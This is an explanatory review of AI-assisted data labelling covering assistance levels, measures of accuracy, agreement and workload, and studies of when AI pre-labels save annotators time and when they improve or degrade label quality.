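# How the degree of AI assistance affects human annotators: accuracy, speed and mental workload

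## What is AI-assisted labelling, and how are its effects measured?

Data annotation means attaching labels to raw data, such as photographs, videos or text, so that machine-learning systems can learn from it. For a self-driving truck, an annotator draws a box around every person, vehicle and traffic cone in a camera image and names the object in each box. For a customer-service chatbot, an annotator reads a message and picks the customer's purpose from a list. In AI-assisted labelling, a model proposes labels first, and the annotator starts from these instead of from an unlabelled item.

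Labels are used both to train models and to test them. In training, a model learns to reproduce the labels, including the annotators' mistakes. In testing, the model's predictions are compared with the labels, so a correct prediction is marked wrong if the label is wrong. *SAM 3* (2025), a paper on a model that outlines every instance of a named thing in an image, describes 5.2 million annotated images for training and a separate benchmark for testing. In one part of that benchmark, three annotators labelled every item so that the researchers could also measure how well people do the task. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias in the Loop* that datasets produced by people and AI together are used to train the next models, whose suggestions then go to the next annotators, so an error that one annotator misses can reappear in later suggestions.

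The main reason to give annotators AI assistance is that labelling by hand is slow. In a preliminary trial reported in *Assisted Data Annotation for Business Process Information Extraction from Textual Documents* (Neuberger, van der Aa and colleagues, 2024), experts took up to 25 minutes to annotate one description of a business process. Such descriptions average 168 words.

### Degrees of assistance

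Lin and Mutludogan (2026), in *Software-Engineered Human-AI Annotation Systems for Safety-Critical Perception Pipelines*, divide annotation into manual, semi-automatic and fully automatic. The semi-automatic category is broad and includes most experiments on annotators, so it helps to split it further. Two items will serve as examples throughout. The first is a photograph of a quarry with a truck, a person and two cones, much like the scenes that Lin and Mutludogan's annotators labelled for Volvo's autonomous trucks. The second is a message to a phone company, "Why does my call drop every time I drive to work?", from the experiment by Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*. Its correct label is "Network Complaints", one of 21 available labels.

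Without AI help, the annotator draws four boxes on the photograph and chooses a class for each. For the message, the annotator reads down an alphabetical list of 21 labels and clicks one.

A shortened or ranked list makes some labels easier to choose, but the annotator still decides. Desmond and colleagues used a model to rank the 21 labels by probability and showed only the top five, each with a bar for the model's confidence. Annotators could click "View More" to see the rest. For the photograph, the annotator would still draw the boxes, but "truck" and "wheel loader" would appear at the top of the class menu.

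A written suggestion gives the annotator a proposed answer but does not fill in the form. For example, a line under the message reads "Suggested: Network Complaints", or a line under the photograph lists a truck, a person and two cones. The annotator has to read and judge the suggestion, and still has to do all the drawing or clicking.

A pre-label is an answer filled in before the annotator starts, such as four boxes drawn on a photograph or a highlighted category like "Network Complaints". Agreeing with it takes one click, but how much work disagreeing takes depends on the interface. Beck and colleagues showed annotators a table from a company report with an emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. Half of those who answered "incorrect" then had to type in the right value, and the other half did not. In the *SAM 3* pipeline, annotators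 first accept or reject each proposed outline, then say whether any object still lacks one. Only the images that fail this last check go to someone who redraws the outlines by hand.

In automatic labelling, the model's output becomes the final label. People may inspect a random sample, only the items where the model is unsure, or nothing. *SAM 3* reports a gradual move towards automatic labelling. At first, people verified the outlines. Their accept-or-reject decisions were then used to train AI verifiers, which took over these checks and left people with the harder cases. One of the resulting datasets was labelled without human involvement.

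These degrees are ranked by how much of the answer is in place before the annotator acts, and the steps between them are not necessarily equal. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) calls its conditions a "sliding scale of assistance", from no assistance to written suggestions to highlighted labels, which seems about right. The ranking does not determine how strongly each form sways annotators. For example, a short list with a 95% confidence bar on its top entry might well sway them more than a bare line of text.

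### Degree of assistance and AI reliability

How much of the work the AI does and how often it is right are separate variables. They are easy to confuse because more accurate models tend to be given more of the work.

Suppose a team compares written suggestions from an old model, which is right 60% of the time, with pre-labels from a new model, which is right 90% of the time. If the annotators with pre-labels produce better labels, the team can't tell whether the improvement came from filling in the labels in advance or from using a more accurate model. Written suggestions from the new model might have produced the same gain, or even a larger one if pre-labelling does harm. To separate the two effects, the team would need two more groups, one with written suggestions from the new model and one with pre-labels from the old model.

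Schroeder and colleagues held reliability fixed by generating one set of suggestions with GPT-4 and showing it in several forms, so any difference between those groups comes from the form. Desmond and colleagues kept the interface fixed and used two versions of the model. The weaker version's top suggestion was right for 44% of items and the stronger version's for 59%, while the correct label appeared in the top five for 86% and 94%. The weaker version also gave more extreme confidence scores, which annotators could see, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of reliability from that of displayed confidence. Designs that change only one variable at a time also cannot show whether a pre-label does more harm than a hint when the AI is poor, because that requires varying both form and reliability.

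### Measures of label quality

Most studies score annotators against a gold standard, a set of reference labels that the researchers take as correct. Accuracy is the simplest score:

accuracy = correct labels / all labels

An accuracy score is only as good as the reference labels used to calculate it. Beck and colleagues studied a task with one right answer and used reference labels from a two-step process with experts. Schroeder and colleagues asked people to tag themes in conversations about vaccines and community life, where several answers are defensible. Their reference was whatever at least three of five unassisted annotators had chosen, so "accuracy" there means agreement with the majority of those annotators.

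Accuracy also fails for tasks in which the annotator has to find things. An image has countless places where there is no cone, and nobody can sensibly count each of them as a correct answer, as Lin and Mutludogan note. Researchers use three other scores instead:

precision = correct finds / everything the annotator marked

recall = correct finds / everything there was to find

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

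If an image contains ten cones and an annotator draws eight boxes, six of them on real cones, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. Neuberger and colleagues also used F1 to score the words and relations that annotators marked in process descriptions.

A box also has to be in the right place. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover between them:

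IoU = area of overlap / area of union

If a gold box is 100 pixels square and an annotator's box of the same size is shifted 25 pixels to the right, the two share 7,500 square pixels and together cover 12,500, so IoU is 0.60. Many studies count a box as correct at 0.50 or above, so this one would pass, though it would fail at a threshold of 0.75. Model evaluations often summarise performance as mean average precision (mAP), which averages precision over different levels of recall and then over object classes. A stricter version repeats the calculation at IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

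Without a gold standard, researchers often fall back on agreement between annotators. Raw agreement flatters them when one label dominates. If two annotators each answer "no cone" for 90% of images, independently and at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, takes this into account:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Had those two annotators agreed on 90% of images, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha, which Schroeder and colleagues used, starts from disagreement:

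alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It can handle missing labels, and on graded scales it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. For all of these coefficients, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. None of them measures correctness, and annotators who have all seen the same pre-label can agree because they copied the same mistake.

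### Time, undercorrection and overcorrection

Time per item usually runs from when the item appears to when the annotator submits it. A few very long times, whether from breaks or hard items, can distort the average. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) timed 180 video-labelling sessions by 18 annotators and reports the gain from assistance as a median. Desmond and colleagues used the average, but first replaced any time below a person's 5th percentile or above their 95th with the value at that percentile. The recorded time can also include tasks other than labelling. Schroeder and colleagues asked assisted annotators to rate the suggestions on every item, and they warn that this may account for some of the time those annotators took.

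When annotators check pre-labels, they can go wrong in two opposite ways, and Beck and colleagues give each its own rate:

undercorrection = wrong pre-labels accepted / all wrong pre-labels

overcorrection = correct pre-labels rejected / all correct pre-labels

The denominators matter. Beck and colleagues scored each annotator on seven tables, four with a wrong pre-label and three with a correct one. Someone who clicked "correct" every time would score 43% for accuracy, with 100% undercorrection and no overcorrection. Someone who clicked "incorrect" every time would score 57%. Neither person has looked at anything, and the second comes out ahead only because the set held more wrong pre-labels than correct ones. With an AI that is right nine times in ten, the same two habits would score 90% and 10%. If r is the AI's reliability, the relation is:

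accuracy = r × (1 − overcorrection) + (1 − r) × (1 − undercorrection)

So annotators' accuracy can rise when the AI improves, even if they have become no better at catching its errors. "Accuracy" in this formula means correctly accepting or rejecting the AI's label, so an annotator who rightly rejects a label counts as accurate even if they then enter another wrong one.

Some studies report only how often annotators accept suggestions. Lin and Mutludogan distinguish suggestions that annotators kept unchanged from those they edited and kept, which is useful for boxes because people often adjust a box slightly instead of rejecting it. An acceptance rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many suggestions were correct. Accepting 90% of suggestions is reasonable if 95% are correct, but if only 60% are correct, the annotator accepted at least 30 errors in every 100 suggestions.

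### Workload

Researchers mostly measure how hard the work feels with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the American space agency's research on pilots. According to NASA's manual, people rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales. From each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, they also pick the one that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they pick it, from 0 to 5. The ratings and weights below are invented, for an annotator at the end of a session.

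| Scale | What it asks | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and searching did it take? | 70 | 5 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity? | 10 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure? | 60 | 4 |
| Performance | How successful were you? (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 2 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work? | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged were you? | 30 | 1 |

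The weighted score is calculated by multiplying each rating by its weight, adding the products and dividing by 15, which gives 58.7 here. The raw score, or raw TLX, doesn't use the pairwise comparisons. It is the average of the six ratings, which is 45 here.

Many studies use the raw version because it is quicker. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 29 comparisons and found the raw score sometimes more sensitive than the weighted one, sometimes less and sometimes equal. However, the two scores can differ considerably in size. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, computed both from the same ratings and got 65.29 weighted and 51.81 raw. That group had only seven people, so the size of the gap means little, but a weighted score from one paper is not comparable with a raw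 score from another. Altering the questionnaire also prevents comparison across papers. Neuberger and colleagues dropped physical and temporal demand and turned "performance" into a question about uncertainty, so their totals can be compared only between their own conditions.

Hart, who helped create the scale, cautions that there is no agreed score above which workload is too high, and that people rate a task partly against whatever they did just before it. Workload and performance can also diverge. A monitoring task with almost nothing to do can feel very demanding because it is dull, which may be relevant to annotators who check pre-labels that are nearly always right.

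### Over-reliance, automation bias, complacency and anchoring

Four terms recur in explanations of why people accept an AI's errors, and researchers use them loosely. Desmond and colleagues treat over-reliance and automation bias as the same thing, and Beck and colleagues define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely. Distinguishing the terms is more useful because different observations are relevant to each.

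Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong. Researchers can detect it from the final labels if they look separately at the items the AI got wrong. Desmond and colleagues counted how often annotators chose the model's top suggestion, first across all items and then across those where the suggestion was wrong. The overall count cannot reveal over-reliance, because even annotators who never made a mistake would agree with the model whenever it was right. An unassisted group also helps, because some people would have picked the same wrong label without the AI.

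Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated recommendation in place of one's own search and judgement. It depends on how the annotator reached the answer, so someone who studied a table carefully but misunderstood the rules and accepted a wrong figure has not shown it. Better evidence than an accepted error alone would be annotators who label an item correctly on their own and then switch to the AI's wrong answer after seeing it, or a log of people accepting a pre-label before opening the document it came from.

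Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. To measure it, researchers have to observe the checking itself, through eye movements, scrolling or zooming, because a complacent annotator's final labels can all be correct if the AI happens to make no errors during the session. A quick glance doesn't prove complacency, since it may be all the checking that is warranted when a model errs once in ten thousand items.

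Anchoring is the pull of a first value or answer on a later judgement. It is easiest to see when answers vary by degree. For example, researchers could ask two groups to correct a box drawn around a truck, giving one group a box that is too wide and the other a box that is too narrow. If the first group's corrected boxes are still wider than the second group's, the starting box has influenced them. The same effect should appear when the first box comes from a colleague instead of a machine. Schroeder and colleagues showed different groups the same written suggestions, with or without a note that they came from AI. A difference in uptake between the groups would mean that the source matters. Equal uptake would fit anchoring, but it could also mean that annotators guessed the source without being told.

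### Study designs

In a between-subject design, each participant works under only one condition, as in the experiments by Desmond and colleagues and by Schroeder and colleagues. In a within-subject design, each participant works under every condition, which removes differences between people from the comparison but lets practice in one condition carry over to the next. A crossover design is a within-subject design in which different participants take the conditions in different orders, so that practice does not favour any one condition. Neuberger and colleagues used a crossover design with 31 people and four conditions, rotating the order so that every condition came first equally often.

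When different people work under different conditions, differences between the people can be mistaken for effects of the conditions. In Lin and Mutludogan's main experiment, three annotators each used two of the six workflows being compared. One person did the manual labelling and another did the workflow in which two models ran in parallel, so a difference in speed between those workflows may come from a difference between those two people.

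In a "Wizard of Oz" study, researchers write the AI's supposed suggestions themselves, so they can decide how many are wrong and where the errors appear. Beck and colleagues planted figures from the wrong year or emissions category, misspelt numbers, and figures that broke the task's definitions. Because annotators who can spot invented errors may still miss real ones, they based these on errors language models had made on the same kind of table.

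## When does AI assistance save annotators time?

An annotator who starts from a pre-label doesn't have to produce the answer, but still has to read the item, check the pre-label against it and fix any mistakes. This can take more or less time than labelling from scratch. In experiments, pre-labels have saved anywhere from no detectable time to more than three quarters of the annotation time, and a simple model explains much of that range.

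### A time model and its break-even point

Every pre-label costs the annotator some checking time, and some of them also cost correction time:

average time with pre-labels = checking time + share changed × time to change one

Assistance therefore saves time as long as

share changed < (time from scratch − checking time) / time to change one

Suppose an item takes 20 seconds to label from scratch, 8 seconds to check and 25 seconds to change. Changing a label can take longer than making one because the annotator first has to undo the wrong answer. Checking a pre-label is 12 seconds faster than labeling from scratch, but each change adds 25 seconds, so assistance saves time only if fewer than 48% (12 / 25) of the pre-labels need changing.

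| Share of pre-labels changed | Average time per item | Compared with 20 s from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 s | 60% less |
| 20% | 13 s | 35% less |
| 48% | 20 s | the same |
| 70% | 25.5 s | 28% more |

The first row shows the maximum saving. Even a perfect AI can't save more than 60% of annotators' time here if a person still checks every label at the same speed.

The share changed is not the same as the share that is wrong. With r again standing for the AI's reliability:

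share changed = r × overcorrection + (1 − r) × (1 − undercorrection)

A time saving is hard to interpret without an accuracy figure, because annotators also save time when they miss errors. If the AI is right for 60% of items, an annotator who catches every error and rejects no correct label changes 40% of the labels and averages 18 seconds per item. An annotator who misses half of the errors changes 20% and averages 13 seconds, but 20% of the finished labels are wrong.

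### Studies that found large savings

Immune checkpoint inhibitors, a group of cancer drugs, often cause side effects that doctors record only in free-text notes. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised crossover study in which 17 research staff searched these notes for six side effects. They recorded each one's severity, whether the doctor blamed the drug and how certain the doctor was. Each person labelled ten notes unaided and ten with an AI that had already filled in the fields and highlighted the passages supporting its answers.

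The median time per note fell 43%, from 428 to 242 seconds. The estimated saving was 2.71 minutes (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.89) after accounting for repeated measurements from each person. Accuracy did not fall. The share of notes with all six current severity grades correct rose from 19.4% to 25.9%, which was just statistically significant. The share of individual grades that were correct rose from 80.0% to 84.3%, which was not significant. Accuracy in judging whether the doctor blamed the drug improved more clearly, from 86.4% to 92.8%.

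Annotators recorded their unaided labels in a spreadsheet, though, while for the assisted notes they used a purpose-built tool with keyboard shortcuts. Some of the 43% saving may come from the better tool, and measuring how much would require a group that used the same tool with empty fields. The AI also did well on notes from this collection. When the researchers ran it on new notes for three months, its severity grades fully matched a human reviewer's on only 62% of them. A reviewer working from those pre-labels would have had to change something in the other 38%, so the time saved on new notes might well be smaller.

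The second large saving comes from fertility clinics, where staff use ultrasound to count and measure follicles, the fluid-filled sacs in which eggs mature. In *An artificial intelligence platform for automated measurement and count estimation*, Wygocki, Zapała and colleagues (2026) timed three experts on 25 scans. Measuring by hand took an average of 220 seconds per scan. Reviewing and correcting the AI's measurements took 80 seconds, or 100 including the computer's processing time. But every expert did the assisted round a month after measuring the same scans by hand, so practice may account for part of the gain. Several of the researchers work for the company behind the platform.

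In routine use, sonographers changed only 3.6% of the platform's follicles and left 71% of scans untouched. The follicles they added came to only 1.5% of the total. But on a test set that three experts had labelled together, the AI missed 31% of the follicles, and most of those it missed were small. Carelessness does not explain the whole gap, because small follicles matter less late in treatment and experts working alone also missed between 15% and 29% of the follicles in the test set. The low rate of changes helps to explain why reviewing was fast, but it does not prove that the pre-labels were right.

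In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), Mikulová, Straka and colleagues tested pre-labels on a Czech treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked. Annotators link each word to the word it depends on and label the first word's function, such as subject or object. Four annotators each worked through eight texts of 1,250 words, annotating four from scratch and starting from a parser's analysis for the other four. Some of the texts also came with other aids, such as automatic rule checks.

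According to the researchers, annotating from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long on average as annotating pre-labelled text. This figure seems to be an average of separate ratios, which gives a lot of weight to one very fast annotator. The ratio of total times is about 1.4. The fast annotator needed 630 minutes for the four texts from scratch and 260 for the four pre-labelled ones, while another needed 845 and 740. In two of the 16 comparisons, the pre-labelled text took longer. Accuracy was almost identical. Without other aids, annotators linked 96.5% of words correctly with or without pre-labels, and got both link and function right for 95.0% with pre-labels and 94.5% without.

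### Studies that found little or no saving

In *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), two ophthalmologists, both co-authors, drew boxes around signs of diabetic damage in 36 retinal images. For each image, one doctor started from AI boxes and the other worked by hand, and they swapped roles between two groups of images. The difference in time was not significant (p = 0.52). Its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.4 seconds faster with AI to 14.3 seconds slower, which rules out a large saving per image but not a modest one.

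The doctors confirmed significantly more lesions with AI (p = 0.0058). Almost all of the extra ones were microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are easy to overlook. Kim and colleagues plausibly interpret this as better detection in about the same time, but they compared the number of boxes and did not check the extra ones against a gold standard. The final version of their detector was also weak. On test images, only 55% of its boxes marked real lesions, and it found 43% of the lesions. Some of the extra boxes could therefore be false alarms that the doctors accepted, and the researchers call for a study of how often this happens.

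Haunss, Kuhn and colleagues (2020) report the other careful null result in *Integrating Manual and Automatic Annotation*. Six experienced annotators marked and classified political claims, such as a party's demand for better housing for refugees, in German newspaper articles on migration. They worked through four rounds of ten articles, with AI suggestions in two of the rounds. The suggestions cut the median time per passage from 39.9 to 35.6 seconds, about 10%, but most of that gain came from two annotators. Two others saw hardly any difference, and the remaining two were slightly slower with the AI.

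Once the researchers controlled for differences between annotators, the time saving was no longer statistically significant. The estimate barely changed, at about 42 seconds per article, but with only six annotators it became too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The evidence for improved quality was slightly stronger. Recall rose from 0.74 to 0.80, and it rose for every annotator, while precision stayed about the same (0.82 and 0.81). F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.80 overall but fell for two of the six.

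Schroeder and colleagues also found that crowdworkers were no faster with language-model suggestions, although those workers had the extra job of rating each suggestion.

### Why the savings differ so much

Pre-labels save the most time when an answer is slow to produce but quick to check. Fernández-Moreno, Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications*, studied microscope images of steel in which experts assign every pixel to one of five materials. Labelling 82 images from scratch took 170 hours, or more than two hours per image. Starting from outlines drawn by simple algorithms cut this by 78%, to 37 hours, or 27 minutes per image. The outlines were imperfect, but two materials cover more than 95% of the pixels in each type of steel, so an expert can quickly see whether a large region is right and redraw only the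 parts that are wrong.

Annotating political claims is different because most of the work is reading. The AI found 73% of the claims, so annotators still had to read the whole article to find the other 27%. The suggestions could save only some of the time spent marking claims. Whenever annotators have to find things, checking the AI's work includes searching for what it missed, which can take almost as long as the original task.

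The treebank falls between the two. On similar text, the parser got both link and function right for about nine words in ten, yet total time fell by less than 30%, from about 9 seconds per word to about 6.5. If correcting a word takes as long as labelling it from scratch, corrections would average 0.9 seconds per word and checking the other 5.6. This rough estimate suggests that annotators spent most of their time understanding the sentence, which a parser cannot do for them.

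An item's length doesn't determine whether AI assistance saves time. In an experiment reported in *AnnoABSA* (2026), eight people marked opinions in short texts and took 24.2 seconds per example with AI suggestions and 34.8 without, a significant saving of 30%. Greater length multiplies the time gained or lost on each part of the item. Suppose that drawing a box takes 6 seconds, checking a suggested one takes 2 and fixing a wrong one takes another 8. If 10% of the suggested boxes are wrong, assistance saves 3.2 seconds per box on average, or 96 seconds on an image with 30 objects. If 60% are wrong, it adds 0.8 seconds per box, or 24 seconds on the same image.

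The two medical imaging studies fit this pattern. The follicle detector correctly identified 94% of the structures it marked, and the experts saved the most time on scans with many follicles. Doctors using the much weaker retinal detector tended to be 7 seconds faster on images with few lesions and 18 seconds slower on images with many. Neither retinal difference was significant on its own, and Kim and colleagues present them only as a hypothesis to test.

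Pre-labels save little time when annotators have to change most of them. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) covers FrameNet annotation, a demanding task in which people mark the kind of situation a word evokes and the phrases that fill its roles. For "sell", the roles would include the seller, the buyer and the goods. Pre-labels saved 1.99 minutes per sentence, which the researchers consider small. Annotators had edited the machine's proposal in 65% of the final sets of labels and had made another 17.5% from scratch. With pre-labels they also produced more labels, and more varied ones, so as with the retinal images, time per item may understate the benefit.

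*Human-AI Collaboration for Policy Document Annotation* (Yuan, 2022), a master's thesis from Delft, suggests that bad pre-labels can slow annotators down a lot. In the study, 192 crowdworkers summarised a policy document, chose its policy type from a list and named the country. Workers without AI took 16 minutes 46 seconds on average, those with good suggestions took 6 minutes 48 seconds, and those with bad suggestions took 27 minutes 2 seconds. Under the model, the third group spent time checking the suggestions and then still had to do most of the work.

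The size of these differences is unreliable. The good and bad suggestions seem to belong to two different documents, so the third group may have had a harder text. Yuan also approved only 192 of 567 submissions, and one of the accuracy figures doesn't match its counts. The other scores are still informative. Summaries earned 49% of the available points without AI, 97% with good suggestions and 30% with bad ones. But on the country question, even the good suggestions lowered the score, from 91% to 57%. Most workers in that group named the country but included irrelevant words, probably because they kept the AI's wording, and they were fast partly because they didn't edit.

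### Practice

Annotators get faster as they learn a task, and in many projects the AI improves over the same period. *Correction as Annotation* (Pizzorno, 2026) describes one expert who corrected a parser's analysis of medieval Latin inventories from Marseille over nine rounds. After each round, the corrected sentences became training data for the next parser. The share of words and punctuation marks that needed correcting fell from 54% to 14–18%, and the time per sentence fell from 2.57 to 0.50 minutes.

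The better parser can't explain the whole drop from 2.57 to 0.50 minutes. If time depended only on the number of corrections, a fall in the correction rate from 54% to 14% would have reduced it to 0.67 minutes, and any time spent checking would have kept it higher. The expert must also have become quicker at making corrections, most likely from having learned the texts and the tool. Without a comparison group labelling from scratch, there is no way to tell how fast this expert would have become unaided.

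Practice can easily save annotators as much time as AI does. In the political-claims experiment, each further round cut about 30 seconds per article, with or without AI suggestions, while the suggestions cut about 42 seconds. Rounds with and without suggestions alternated, so the two effects could be measured separately. In a field study that Gallifant and colleagues ran before their randomised crossover experiment, two coordinators also became faster with practice, averaging 161 seconds per note with AI over three months. The researchers compare this with 600 seconds unaided, which would make work with AI almost four times as fast, but the 600 seconds is an estimate. In the crossover experiment, where they timed unaided work and balanced the order of the conditions, the gain was less than half as large.

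### Processing time and the cost of the AI

Of these studies, only Wygocki and colleagues add the AI's processing time to the person's time for each item. Fernández-Moreno and colleagues report it separately, and their slowest method needed about 20 minutes for all 82 images, which is negligible compared with 37 hours. For the clinical notes, timing began when the person opened a note whose fields the AI had already filled in. The treebank, retinal and political-claims times also cover only the annotators' work. Leaving out processing time is reasonable when a computer can prepare the pre-labels overnight. If the annotator has to wait for each one, waiting time should be added to checking time in the model.

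The larger omission is usually the time people spend preparing the AI or its output. In the steel study, an expert picked the best outline for each image from the output of five methods, apparently before the timing started. Haunss and colleagues point out that their reported times exclude the time needed to train their AI, which learned to find claims from 342 articles that people had annotated by hand. If preparing an AI took 40 hours and it then saved 42 seconds per article, a project would need to annotate about 3,400 articles to recover the time. The number would be lower if the project needed labels for the training articles anyway.

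## How accurate must the AI be before it improves the labels?

Pre-labels improve a dataset only if annotators who start from them end up with fewer wrong labels than they would working alone. A more accurate AI makes this more likely, but how accurate it must be depends on how often annotators keep its right answers and correct its wrong ones.

### A formula for final accuracy

The accuracy formula given earlier scored only the decision to accept or reject a pre-label. An annotator who rejects a wrong pre-label also has to enter the right one, so the accuracy of the finished labels depends on c, the chance that the replacement is right. If every item has one correct label, and r is again the AI's reliability, o the overcorrection rate and u the undercorrection rate:

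final accuracy = r × (1 − o) + (1 − r) × (1 − u) × c

The first term covers the items with a correct pre-label, and the second covers those with a wrong one.

Suppose annotators label 85% of items correctly without help. When they check AI pre-labels, they reject 5% of the correct ones, accept 40% of the wrong ones, and replace the other wrong ones with the right answer. If the AI is right 80% of the time, final accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 88%. If it is right half the time, final accuracy is 77.5%, which is worse than the annotators would do alone. The AI must be right about 71% of the time for final accuracy to match the annotators' unaided 85%.

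| AI reliability | Final accuracy | Compared with annotators alone | Compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.5% | 7.5 points lower | 27.5 points higher |
| 71.4% | 85% | the same | 13.6 points higher |
| 80% | 88% | 3 points higher | 8 points higher |
| 92.3% | 92.3% | 7.3 points higher | the same |
| 98% | 94.3% | 9.3 points higher | 3.7 points lower |

The last column contains another break-even point. Once the AI is right more than 92% of the time, these annotators introduce more errors than they correct, and the dataset would be more accurate if they left the AI's labels unchanged.

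Both points depend heavily on how annotators behave. If they accepted only 20% of the wrong pre-labels, the AI would need to be right a third of the time to beat unaided work. If they accepted 70%, it would need to be right 85% of the time. A rule such as "pre-labels help above 70% accuracy" can therefore hold only for a particular task, interface and group of people.

It is easy to overestimate c, because the items an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with crowdworkers on questions about science, long documents, factual claims and deception. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the crowdworkers' majority answer was correct on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the majority right on 8.9% of the questions, so even people who ignored the AI completely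 would have corrected only about 29% of its errors.

The same researchers took the questions the model was least confident about and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Most of the benefit came from people adopting the model's correct answers rather than catching its mistakes.

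### Why the error rates do not stay fixed

The table holds o and u constant as the AI improves, but real annotators adjust to how reliable they think the AI is. Suppose its reliability rises from 80% to 90%. If u stayed at 40%, final accuracy would rise from 88% to 91.5%. If annotators became less careful and u rose to 70%, final accuracy would reach only 88.5%.

People value an AI tool less after seeing it make more errors, though the drop may be too small. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a prize of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the bids reflect expectations alone,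 participants expected to succeed 54% of the time after seeing one failure and 42% after seeing five. That is a drop of 12 points, while the tool's observed success rate dropped by 40 points, from 90% to 50%. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have been allowing for their own mistakes too.

A better AI can also make people careless. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which recruiters with a more accurate AI read résumés less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A run of correct answers might have a similar effect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.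 The radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, and between 20% and 46%, depending on their experience, when it was wrong. No group saw errors from the start, so the study can't show how much the opening run contributed. Beck and colleagues varied the accuracy of the first three pre-labels and found that it made no difference to how annotators treated the next seven.

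The experiment by Desmond and colleagues best illustrates how changes in u can cancel out a better model. They assigned 54 crowdworkers to label 79 customer messages each, either unaided or with a shortlist of five labels, which came from either the weaker or the stronger model. Unaided workers got 72% right. Those with the weaker model got 79%, a significant improvement, and those with the stronger model got 78%, which was not significantly different from either group.

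The weaker model helped even though its top suggestion was wrong more often than right, because its shortlist usually contained the right label. When workers with this model chose from the shortlist, they were right about 83% of the time and took 6.5 seconds, against 9.4 seconds for unaided workers. When they opened the full list, they were right 66% of the time and took 14.7 seconds. The messages for which they opened the full list were probably harder, but the list was also awkward to search because it was sorted by the model's confidence instead of alphabetically. Over all messages, the weaker model saved only about half a second.

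The stronger model's top suggestion was right more often, but workers' labels were no better with it. When the top suggestion was wrong, workers chose it 11% of the time with the weaker model and 26% with the stronger one. Only u differed much between the models; the other terms of the formula, calculated from the published figures, were similar. Workers passed over a correct top suggestion about 12% of the time with the weaker model and 10% with the stronger, and c was about 0.8 for both. If workers had followed the stronger model's wrong suggestions only 11% of the time, their accuracy would have been about 83%.

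Desmond and colleagues suspect that the weaker model made people wary because it was often confidently wrong. That is plausible, but the two models also erred on different messages. The stronger model presumably got the easy ones right, so its remaining errors may have been ones that people would have made anyway. In the questionnaire, workers did not rate either model as significantly more accurate, so if they trusted the stronger one more, they may not have been aware of it.

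### Pre-labels that were wrong half the time

In *The DALPHI annotation framework & how its pre-annotations can improve annotator efficiency* (2018), Greinacher and Horn tested how good pre-labels have to be. They asked 66 people with no annotation experience to mark the names of people and organisations in 14 German news articles containing 310 such names. Each person worked through four blocks of text, two with pre-labels and two without. The researchers simulated the AI to fix its recall at 10%, 50% or 90%.

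Pre-labels at 10% recall made no significant difference to speed or quality. At 50%, participants marked 87.6% of the names correctly, against 83.9% without help, and missed 36% fewer. They also took about 1.7 seconds less per correct name, from a baseline of 8.2 seconds. The saving varied widely between people (±3.6 seconds), so some probably became slower. Pre-labels at 90% recall also improved performance significantly, and only they reduced the workload participants reported. None of the three levels made the job feel significantly less monotonous.

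With the example rates used earlier, an AI that is right half the time would lower annotators' accuracy to 77.5%, but these participants improved. If they wrongly changed 5% of the correct pre-labels, then by the formula they must have correctly labelled about 80% of the names that the AI got wrong. That is close to their unaided accuracy and far above the 60% in the example.

The kind of error explains most of this. Greinacher and Horn copied their simulated mistakes from those of a real model, and about 70% of that model's mistakes were names it had failed to mark. When a pre-label is missing, the annotator has to find the name in plain text as usual and has no wrong answer to accept. If participants found these names at their usual rate of 84%, they needed to fix only about 70% of the remaining errors, such as a highlight that covered half a name, to reach the observed result. The 50%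 accuracy in this experiment was therefore much easier for annotators to handle than a model that fills in every item and is wrong half the time.

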